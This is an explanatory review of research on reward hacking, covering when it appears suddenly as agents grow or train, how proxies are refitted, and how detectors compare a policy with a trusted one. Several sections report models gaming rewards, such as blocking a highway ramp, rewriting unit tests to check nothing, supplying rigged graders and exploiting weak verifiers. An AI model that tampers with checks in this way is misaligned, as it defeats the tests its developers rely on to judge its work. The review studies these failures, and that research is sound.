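# Sudden onset of reward hacking as capability and optimization increase, and what it means for repeatedly refitted proxies

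## What are reward hacking and refitting, and what would count as a sudden onset?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing an action in each situation) to collect more reward. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they usually train the agent on something easier to measure, called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers actually want, or the best stand-in for it available in an experiment. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true goal.

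An agent can behave well until it reaches some size or amount of training, and only then begin to exploit the proxy. Researchers have reported both slow and abrupt declines. The difference matters for monitoring, because a slow decline gives some warning. It also matters for repair, because designers commonly respond to hacking by correcting the proxy and training again, and the known guarantees that this process converges depend on how much behavior can change with each correction.

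### A traffic controller paid for speed

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls a few autonomous ones. The agent observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then chooses how hard each of its cars accelerates. The designers want short commutes, but in one version of the task they reward average speed instead.

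Average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) confirmed in the same simulator. But a car can also keep the average high without short commutes by stopping on the ramp and never merging.

Some invented numbers show why that pays. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, everyone slows a little and all twenty-one cars travel at 28 meters per second, so the average is 28. If the ramp car stays put, the twenty highway cars keep going at 30 and the stopped car counts as zero, for an average of about 28.6. The proxy reward has gone up and one passenger never gets home. (With fewer than fourteen cars on the highway the trick would lower the average, so the same proxy would be harmless, at least in this respect,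 on an emptier road.)

Average speed is a different quantity used to represent the same concept, which Pan and colleagues classify as an "ontological" error. Designers can also choose the right quantities but weight them badly, or measure the right quantity in only some of the places that matter. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

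### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal shape. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its total true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

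$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Switching from merging to blocking the ramp is such a change. The definition is still used, for example in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which restates it in a sentence.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable,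 because cleaning only the attic gets more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2).

The safe case stops being safe if the robot can randomize its choices. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 from the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.5 in true reward. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense.

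That makes the definition a weak predictor of hacking. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Part of the reason is that the definition is symmetric. It counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward as well as the reverse, though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change that its proxy ignores.

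Laidlaw and colleagues object that the standard is too restrictive to pick out reasonable proxies. They instead start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the situations and actions that occur under it. Hacking then occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The traffic case meets this definition. Its true reward is the negative of total commute time, which falls from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38 (both in thousands) when the agent optimizes average speed without restraint. This definition is practical because it sets a threshold below which the outcome counts as hacking. The definition of Skalse and colleagues has no such threshold. It identifies when hacking is possible, but whether an agent actually hacks the proxy depends on how well it searches.

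### Optimization power

Pan and colleagues call this searching ability *optimization power* and define it as the "effective search space of policies the agent has access to". No instrument reads it off directly. They vary four things that plausibly enlarge it:

- **Network size.** They change the width and depth of the agent's neural network, which moves the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the task.
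- **Training steps.** An agent that trains for longer has had more chances to find a high-scoring policy, assuming a sensible learning algorithm.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator they round the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. A smaller step permits finer control.
- **Observation quality.** In a simulated epidemic, more random testing gives the agent a better picture of the infections it is trying to manage.

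These are not interchangeable, and none of them is optimization power itself. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent, so they also check the other three.

For language models, researchers often compare finished systems of different general capability. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a coarse measure of capability. Stronger models tend to hack less on this benchmark, although even the strongest still hack sometimes, so more capable models don't always hack more. A better programmer has more exploits to choose from but is also more likely to be able to do the job properly, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

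### Four things that go by the name of threshold

A claim that hacking starts "at a threshold" may mean any of four things, and they have very different consequences.

Sudden onset may mean a *turning point*, the level of optimization past which the true reward begins to fall. But a turning point can be gradual. In the traffic case, commutes might shorten as networks grow and the agent learns to merge smoothly, then lengthen by a second or two with every further doubling in size. Some flawed proxies also produce no turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of many attempts cannot systematically lower the true reward. With other proxies, the true reward declines from the start, or declines and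 then recovers.

A *steep but continuous fall* happens quickly but passes through intermediate values. Suppose the agent blocks the ramp in 5% of *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task) with a network of 1,000 parameters and in 95% with 2,000. If networks of 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 parameters have blocking rates in between, the change is continuous, even though it would look like a jump on a chart that runs from ten parameters to a million.

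Pan and colleagues use the term *phase transition* for a capability threshold at which behavior changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. Their definition rightly covers the agent's behavior as well as its score. In a true *jump between two behaviors*, there is no intermediate behavior, so the trained agent either merges or blocks, however finely one varies the size of the network. But any experiment trains a limited number of networks, and a gap between two neighboring ones could be either a jump or a steep slope.

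Repeated training runs can help here. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared language models trained from different random starting points and found that their scores fell into two clusters, which remained when error was measured continuously. The paper studied abilities, not reward hacking, but the same method can be applied to reward hacking. Anyone claiming a jump also needs to specify whether it occurs in single rollouts, individual agents or the average over many agents. If each run ends up in one of two states and only the odds shift with size, individual agents jump while the average changes smoothly. Similarly, a car either merges or doesn't in a single rollout, but the share of rollouts in which it blocks the ramp can change gradually.

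Finally, the threshold may be a *cut-off that the researcher chose*. Studies of hacking during training often report its *onset*, the step at which hacking becomes common, and somebody has to decide what "common" means. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, whose subject is language models learning to write code, set the line at half of all rollouts. If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts at training step $t$ that hack, their onset is

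$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}.$$

An onset step on its own is not evidence of suddenness, because a run that rises from 49% to 51% crosses the 50% line just as one that jumps from 2% to 98% does. For runs that never reach half, they record the last training step as the onset, so a late onset in their data can also mean that hacking never became dominant. The measure still suits their purpose, which is to predict when hacking takes over and to compare ways of training.

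A cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a model's underlying score rises gradually with its scale $s$, as $z_s = a \log s + b$, while the benchmark reports 1 if $z_s$ exceeds some value $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale, even though the underlying score is continuous. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such effects explain some of the sudden transitions reported in language models but not all of them, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

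### Refitting, and why the size of each shift matters

A designer who discovers that cars are blocking the ramp will usually change the reward, train the agent again, and look at what it does now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes this manual cycle as the common recourse, but one that is slow and depends on expertise. The general term for it is *refitting*, which means repeatedly retraining the proxy, or any model, on data that arose in response to its previous version. In each round, the agent adapts to the deployed proxy, people judge the new behavior, and a new proxy is fitted to their judgments.

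Language-model developers run the same loop with a learned proxy. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that doing this only once has a built-in weakness, because training changes the answers and the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it learned from. To correct this, developers collect new comparisons of the latest answers, retrain the reward model, and train the language model against it again.

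*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies whether and when such a loop settles for predictive models in general. In its standard example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining on the new data changes the predictions, which change the data again. The loop settles at a *stable point*, a model that stays the same when it is refitted on the data it induces. A stable model is the best response to the data it brings about, but another model might bring about better data and do better overall.

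Whether repeated refitting settles depends roughly on how strongly the data respond to each change in the model. Suppose each correction to the proxy shifts the agent's behavior enough to require a further correction half as large. The corrections then run 1, ½, ¼ and shrink toward zero. If each correction instead requires one twice as large, they run 1, 2, 4 and the loop never settles. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), states that for the process to settle, the improvement from refitting on current data must outweigh the loss from the shift that deploying the refitted model will cause.

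This is why an abrupt change of behavior is awkward. In the example with twenty-one cars, the designer could add a penalty to the proxy for leaving a car stopped. Before the penalty, blocking scores about 28.57 and merging scores 28, so an agent that takes the better option will block at a penalty of 0.57 and merge at 0.58. That small change in the proxy completely changes the data. If the designer refits on recent observations alone, she sees stranded cars when the penalty is too low and raises it. Once the penalty is high enough, she sees none, finds no reason in the new data to keep it, and lets it shrink until the cars stop again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw some repair methods oscillate in their simulations. They explain that "small changes in the reward function can cause large changes in policy performance".

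This is a jump as the *proxy* changes with the agent's abilities held fixed, whereas the phase transitions of Pan and colleagues are jumps as the *agent* changes with the proxy held fixed. The two may well have a common cause, but neither implies the other. An agent could switch abruptly to blocking the ramp once its network is large enough and still, at any given size, respond to a slightly higher penalty by waiting slightly less. Whether refitting settles depends on how the agent responds to changes in the proxy, but most of the experiments on sudden hacking vary the agent.

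## Does reward hacking appear suddenly as agents grow or act more finely?

The main evidence that reward hacking can appear suddenly as agents grow comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues. They trained agents of many sizes on deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated tasks, then scored each agent on both the proxy and the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell so abruptly that they called it a phase transition.

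### Four tasks and nine proxies

The traffic task has two road layouts. In one, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. In the other, a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

In the COVID task, the agent decides how strictly a city restricts social contact during an epidemic. The simulator models people catching the disease and recovering, using population figures from Austin, Texas. There are five levels of restriction. Each day the agent sees test results, not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current level. The true reward depends on health, the economy and political cost.

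In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river, seeing only the pixels on the screen and choosing among eighteen actions. In the glucose task, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

The proxies contain the errors described earlier: wrong weights, the wrong quantity for the right concept (ontological), and measurement in too few places (scope).

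| Task | Kind of error | What the proxy does | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Rewards speed in place of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weights | Penalizes harm to health too lightly | No | No |
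| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Counts health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and ontological errors did in three of four. With so few cases and no common scale for the severity of each error, this is a weak reason to fear one kind more than another.

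Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and COVID agents with PPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update. They trained the glucose agent with SAC, which adds a reward for varied choices, and the Riverraid agent with IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. All four transitions occurred in agents trained with PPO. The glucose agent may have shown no transition because of the task, the proxy or the algorithm, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

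### What changed as the networks grew

Each agent has two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Pan and colleagues made both networks wider and deeper together and plotted the proxy and true rewards against the number of parameters. They marked each apparent sudden drop in true reward with a dashed line and examined how the agents on either side behaved.

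In the merging task, where the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This is the most convincing of the transitions because the agent's score dropped where it switched to a different kind of behavior, and there is no gradual path from merging less smoothly to not merging at all.

The COVID switch is subtler. The proxy counted health and the economy but left out politics. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier in an outbreak than smaller ones did. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did better on both things the proxy measured. But restrictions are unpopular when they arrive before the public sees a reason for them, and that lowers the true reward.

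Intermediate behaviors are easier to imagine here. A policy could tighten one day earlier, or three, or ten, with slightly more political cost each time. The drop in true reward may still have been steep, but the timing varies along a scale, unlike the choice between merging and blocking.

In the glucose task, the true reward declined without a transition as networks grew. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk from dangerous glucose levels. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient who cannot afford the safest plan. Larger networks lowered the risk further but gave more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved. Because these networks increased the dose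 rather than switching to a different behavior, one would expect a gradual decline.

It is also an odd example of hacking, since many people would prefer the agent that kept the patient healthier. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with the roles reversed, so that the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts weight on saving money.

Larger networks did not earn less true reward under either Riverraid proxy. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so pursuing this flawed proxy also helped their score. Some agents nevertheless found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing. Individual agents can therefore hack a proxy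 even when true reward does not generally fall as networks grow.

### Longer training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues also tested the three other aspects of optimization power.

They varied training time in Riverraid. The true reward favored staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. This seems to conflict with the table above, in which the Riverraid proxy with the wrong weights causes no fall. The two results can both hold if the table covers only the comparison across network sizes. Including the training result would bring the count to six harmful proxies out of nine, still with four transitions.

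In the traffic task, with network size held fixed, agents with finer control over acceleration earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the COVID task, under the proxy that ignores political cost, more random testing also raised proxy reward and lowered true reward.

These checks support the general claim that more optimization power can make a flawed proxy more harmful, but they don't establish thresholds. Pan and colleagues recorded phase transitions as networks grew. For training time, action resolution and observation quality, they report declines but don't call any of them a transition. Finer actions made hacking worse in the traffic task, but there is no demonstrated level of precision at which an agent suddenly begins to hack.

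### Positive correlation did not prevent hacking

Pan and colleagues found that even the harmful proxies were, with one exception, positively correlated with the true reward. They compared two versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from when it earned the most proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and computed the correlation between its proxy and true rewards across those rollouts. The correlation was usually lower in the trained agent but still clearly positive, except in the merging task with speed as the proxy, where it was negative.

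Proxy and true reward can rise together across each agent's rollouts even when a stronger agent earns more proxy reward and less true reward than a weaker one. Suppose a small network completes two rollouts, earning 10 on both rewards in one and 12 on both in the other. A large network earns 20 in proxy reward and 4 in true reward in its first rollout, then 22 and 6 in its second. Within each network, the rollout that earns more proxy reward also earns more true reward. But moving from the small network to the large one raises the average proxy reward from 11 to 21 and cuts the average true reward from 11 to 5. A designer therefore cannot tell from the correlation within one agent's behavior what will happen when a stronger agent behaves differently.

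Laidlaw and colleagues find, by contrast, that optimization breaks down the correlation. They compare rewards for individual situations and actions, whereas Pan and colleagues compare totals over whole rollouts, so the two findings are compatible. A designer who wants to use correlation as a warning sign would have to choose carefully which of these to compare, and would also need the true reward, which is usually unavailable.

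### How sharp were the transitions?

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from trends in smaller agents will not catch every case of reward hacking. Their traffic result supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that agents switch to hacking at an exact size.

One reason is the spacing of the networks. The sets of policies that they later assembled for a detection benchmark contain between 10 and 23 policies per task. If fifteen networks are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, each is about 1.6 times as large as the one before. A switch between two neighbors could then be a true jump, or a continuous change that takes place while the network grows by 60%. The dashed lines mark where the fall looked sudden on a plot, which is only a way to find candidates for closer study. (Some of the sharpness may also come from the measure, since a car that never merges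 has a commute with no upper limit.)

Results also vary between training runs, so without repeated runs at each size, a difference between two networks of adjacent sizes could come from random initialization rather than the extra parameters.

Later work confirms that the hacking was not a fluke of the original runs, but does not settle whether it appears suddenly. Laidlaw and colleagues retrained agents on traffic, COVID and glucose proxies, with five random starting points for each. Without any restraint, agents trained on the COVID proxy had a median true reward of −29.57, against −12.26 for the base policy, and in traffic they again blocked the ramp. In glucose, with the rewards reversed, the median fell from −72.6 to −599.0 (both in thousands).

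Their main experiments vary how strongly training penalizes departures from the base policy, not the size of the network. In the traffic task, the best version of one such penalty gave a median true reward of −1.34 thousand, better than the base policy, but with a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand over five runs. Most other penalties had a standard deviation of 0.1 thousand or less. Four runs near −1.3 thousand and one between −52 and −58 thousand would produce a spread of that size, and unrestrained hacking scores about −57 thousand. If that is what happened, identically trained agents ended up in one of two very different states by chance. That would fit a sudden jump in individual agents and a smoother change in the odds of hacking, although five runs are too few to establish it.

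Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reused the three simulators, with three random starts, to test ways of repairing a proxy. They describe the same blocked ramps, and COVID agents that keep restrictions high even when infections are low. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic and COVID tasks to compare training methods at different levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. Neither study repeats the sweep over network sizes. The evidence for the thresholds still appears to come from the original experiment, which used small agents in simulators built for other purposes.

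### Can a trusted policy reveal the switch?

If an agent's behavior may change without warning and nobody can observe the true reward directly, a designer needs another way to detect problems. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this called *Polynomaly*. They give a detector a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and the detector must classify unfamiliar policies as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies come from small or medium-sized networks, which tended to behave reasonably in their experiments.

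Their own detectors measure how differently the unfamiliar policy acts. At each step of a rollout, they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance, which for probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ is

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

The Hellinger distance between two policies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose that on one day of the epidemic the trusted policy raises restrictions with probability 0.1, keeps them with probability 0.8 and lowers them with probability 0.1, while the unfamiliar policy's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is then about 0.58. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two. A detector combines the distances over the rollout by taking their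 mean or range, and treats a high value as a sign of trouble.

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher value than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. Scores ran from about 45% to 89%, and no detector did well in every task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 89% in the task with the narrowing highway but only 45% in the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. The range of the Hellinger distance scored 88% in the COVID task and 74% on the narrowing highway. This may be because a COVID policy that tightens early differs from the trusted one on only a few days, which a mean would dilute and a range would pick up. A designer who doesn't know what the hack will look like can't choose the right detector in advance.

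The scores are also imprecise. In the merging task with wrong weights, seven of the ten policies are problematic and three are acceptable, which gives 21 pairs to rank. Ranking one pair incorrectly changes the AUROC by almost five percentage points.

One author labeled the policies in *Polynomaly* by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out policies that seemed ambiguous. Leaving them out is sensible for testing detectors, but those are the policies that would show whether behavior passes through intermediate stages. A high score on the benchmark shows that a detector can tell clear successes from clear failures, which is easier than noticing the early part of a decline.

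A deeper problem with comparing actions is that small differences can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show that two glucose-control policies can choose very similar doses at each step and still produce very different results for patients, because repeatedly giving slightly too little insulin carries glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A detector that checks only for unusual actions could miss this. It could also flag an agent that has found a better way to do the job, because a policy can differ from the trusted one without being harmful.

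Detectors have improved since, but their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports AUROCs of 76% to 85% for its detectors on its own tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a shift from visible symptoms, such as overlong answers, to signals inside the model. One such method looks for outputs whose internal representations lie far from the clusters formed during reward model training. These methods need access to the model's internals, but they don't need a policy already trusted to behave well.

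### Size thresholds in language models

Language models offer another test of whether hacking begins at a particular size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, using a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to award credit for meeting rubric items. At all three sizes, about 39% of newly awarded credit was undeserved at the first checkpoint, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points over training.

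That is good evidence against a threshold between 7 and 32 billion parameters in this setting. All three models were exploiting the verifier by the first checkpoint, so any threshold would have to be below 7 billion. The result does not contradict Pan and colleagues, who varied size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, whereas the largest Qwen model is less than five times the size of the smallest.

In other settings, larger models hack less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for models that answer safety questions about images, although the 32-billion-parameter model still has a hacking rate of 11.9% even with clean data and the better of two reward designs. In *SpecBench*, coding agents with greater general capability also hack less. In the traffic task, by contrast, the policy that scored best on the proxy was harmful, so an agent that searched better was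 more likely to find it.

Hacking also tends to increase with task size. *SpecBench* measures task size by the length of a reference program and hacking by a gap whose 90th percentile grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap is 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so this is a tendency rather than a threshold. But it does suggest that the same model may behave well on short tasks and hack on long ones.

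In the Qwen runs, training time made much more difference than size. Deng and colleagues also measure the onset of hacking in language models over training time.

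## Does reward hacking appear suddenly during training?

In several small experiments, language models went from rarely hacking to hacking in about half or more of their rollouts within 20 to 30 training steps. The timing of this jump is harder to predict. In the largest set of records, Deng and colleagues logged every step of 325 training runs. They found that the onset depends on training details and chance, and cannot be predicted from how often the model hacks at the start.

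### What moves the onset

Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. All runs used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. A standard step covered 16 problems with 16 attempts each, and the runs averaged about 230 steps.

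Every run contained one of two deliberate loopholes. In 305 runs, the model could supply its own grading function, and code that passed it earned as much as code that passed the real tests. In the other 20, code earned full reward if it passed the few worked examples printed with the problem, so a program that merely memorized those examples did as well as a real solution. The researchers planted the loopholes, but the models had to find the exploits. (The prompts for the second loophole did nudge them, by asking for the most minimal code that passes the examples.)

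The definition of a hack differs between the two loopholes. For the first, a rollout counts as a hack if the model supplies a rigged grading function, even if the trick fails or the code also solves the problem. The onset is therefore the step at which the model tries to hack in most rollouts, whether or not hacking raises its reward. For the second, the code must pass every printed example and fail every other test, which excludes honest but buggy attempts.

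Deng and colleagues call the combination of starting model, problem order and training settings a *recipe*. Runs that start from the same model can reach the onset at very different steps under different recipes. Raising the number of attempts per problem, as they did from 16 to 32 and 64, can bring the onset forward. Suppose a model finds the exploit once in 1,000 attempts. A step with 256 attempts then has about a 23% chance of containing at least one hack, and a step with 1,024 attempts has about a 64% chance. Training can only reinforce a hack that has occurred, so reinforcement tends to start at an earlier step when steps are larger. However, if using four times as many attempts per step moves the onset from step 100 to step 50, the model has made twice as many attempts by the onset.

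The order of the problems also affects when reward hacking begins. Putting easy problems first, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come last, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with a hack the model has already discovered.

A model that hacks more often before training can still take longer to reach the onset. One reason may be that the initial rate doesn't measure how well the model can earn reward honestly. Another is that the behavior that eventually dominates may be rare at first. With the second loophole, wrong code that happened to pass the examples was much more common early on than code that memorized them, but memorization eventually became dominant.

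When reward hacking starts also depends heavily on chance. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, changing only the random seed, and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. Since even five-run medians vary this much, comparing a single run of each recipe gives only weak evidence that one is safer than another.

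### Failed hacks, honest work, then successful hacks

Reward hacking can also have a more complicated history than a single onset step would indicate. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed two other models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, through 200 steps of training on LeetCode problems. They allowed the models to change the function that runs the tests but never suggested that they do so.

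From the first step, the models tried to replace the tests in a large share of rollouts. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own code could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they replaced the tests again, this time with ones that checked nothing, and successful hacks dominated the rest of the run. Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in both models across five random seeds.

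By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9% with access and solved 1.9% without it, compared with 6.8% for its counterpart.

Attempted hacks in this run started high and then fell, so someone judging it by attempts might have concluded that training was fixing the problem. There were few successful hacks until about step 25. Many of the early failed attempts would count as hacks under the definition that Deng and colleagues use for their first loophole, so a run like this could reach its onset long before hacking earned any reward.

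Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest work earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems even in this easier set, still returned to hacking.

In the second test, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each training step. A standard step has 256 rollouts, and they tried caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 correct ones. Lower caps shortened the honest period and made successful hacking take over sooner in both models. This is better evidence than the change in difficulty because the problems and the loophole stayed the same. It doesn't fully isolate the cause, since a model that learns from fewer correct solutions also improves less at solving problems.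 Still, the supply of honest reward clearly affects the timing, which supports Deng and colleagues' explanation of why starting with easy problems is dangerous.

The tests do not show why the second round of tampering worked when the first had failed. Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice taught the models what kind of output would pass. It is also possible that a few rollouts happened to contain a working version and that training amplified it.

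### Does the model need to see the exploit first?

Both models in those experiments found a working exploit by themselves, but many models do not. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model receives the puzzle and the code that checks the answer, and returns both. It can solve the puzzle, or alter the puzzle or the checker so that a wrong answer passes. The true reward is exact because a simple calculation on the original puzzle shows whether the answer is right.

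With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to hack over roughly 625 steps. The other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then added a training stage before reinforcement learning, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the checker, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating.

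That was enough to make some of the previously resistant models hack. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but they were exploiting the checker within 100 steps and peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout. The sudden rise in this model therefore depended on a handful of examples it had seen before reinforcement learning, and its initial hacking rate did not reflect them.

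The share of cheating examples also affects when hacking appears. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Three smaller models all hacked latest when the share was 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, hacking reached about 80% of rollouts at every share, and a larger share only got it there sooner. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% version leveled off at about 19%, even though the same model had reached about 60% with no examples. Imitating the honest solutions may have reduced hacking more than imitating the few hacks increased it.

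Here too, hacking began around when progress on the intended task faltered. In the two models that hacked without examples, it began as the true reward leveled off, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B the true reward fell as hacking spread. The published curves show the order of these events better than their speed, because Khalifa and colleagues smoothed the hacking rates with a rolling average, which makes a sharp rise look more gradual.

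*Right in the Right Way* (2026) studied the same puzzle using demonstrations that were 10% hacks. It too found that a model trained only on the proxy quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward for resembling the demonstrations kept hacking minimal.

The puzzle is artificial, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) documented the same kind of tampering in environments used to train commercial models.

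### Planted bonuses

If the aim is only to measure how fast training picks up a flaw, researchers can put the flaw into the reward themselves. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a reward model. One version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other answers directly. To see which would exploit a flaw sooner, they gave a bonus of half a standard deviation to every response that contained the word "absolutely". The share of responses with the word changed as follows:

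| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The first 40 steps gave no warning of the rise in the model that answers directly. Even at step 70, a straight line through the last two measurements would have predicted 35% at step 100, but the actual figure was 95%. Both models made most of the climb within a 30-step interval, possibly much faster, since there are no measurements in between. The reasoning model made the climb about 30 steps earlier, though the experiment doesn't show how much that gap would vary between runs.

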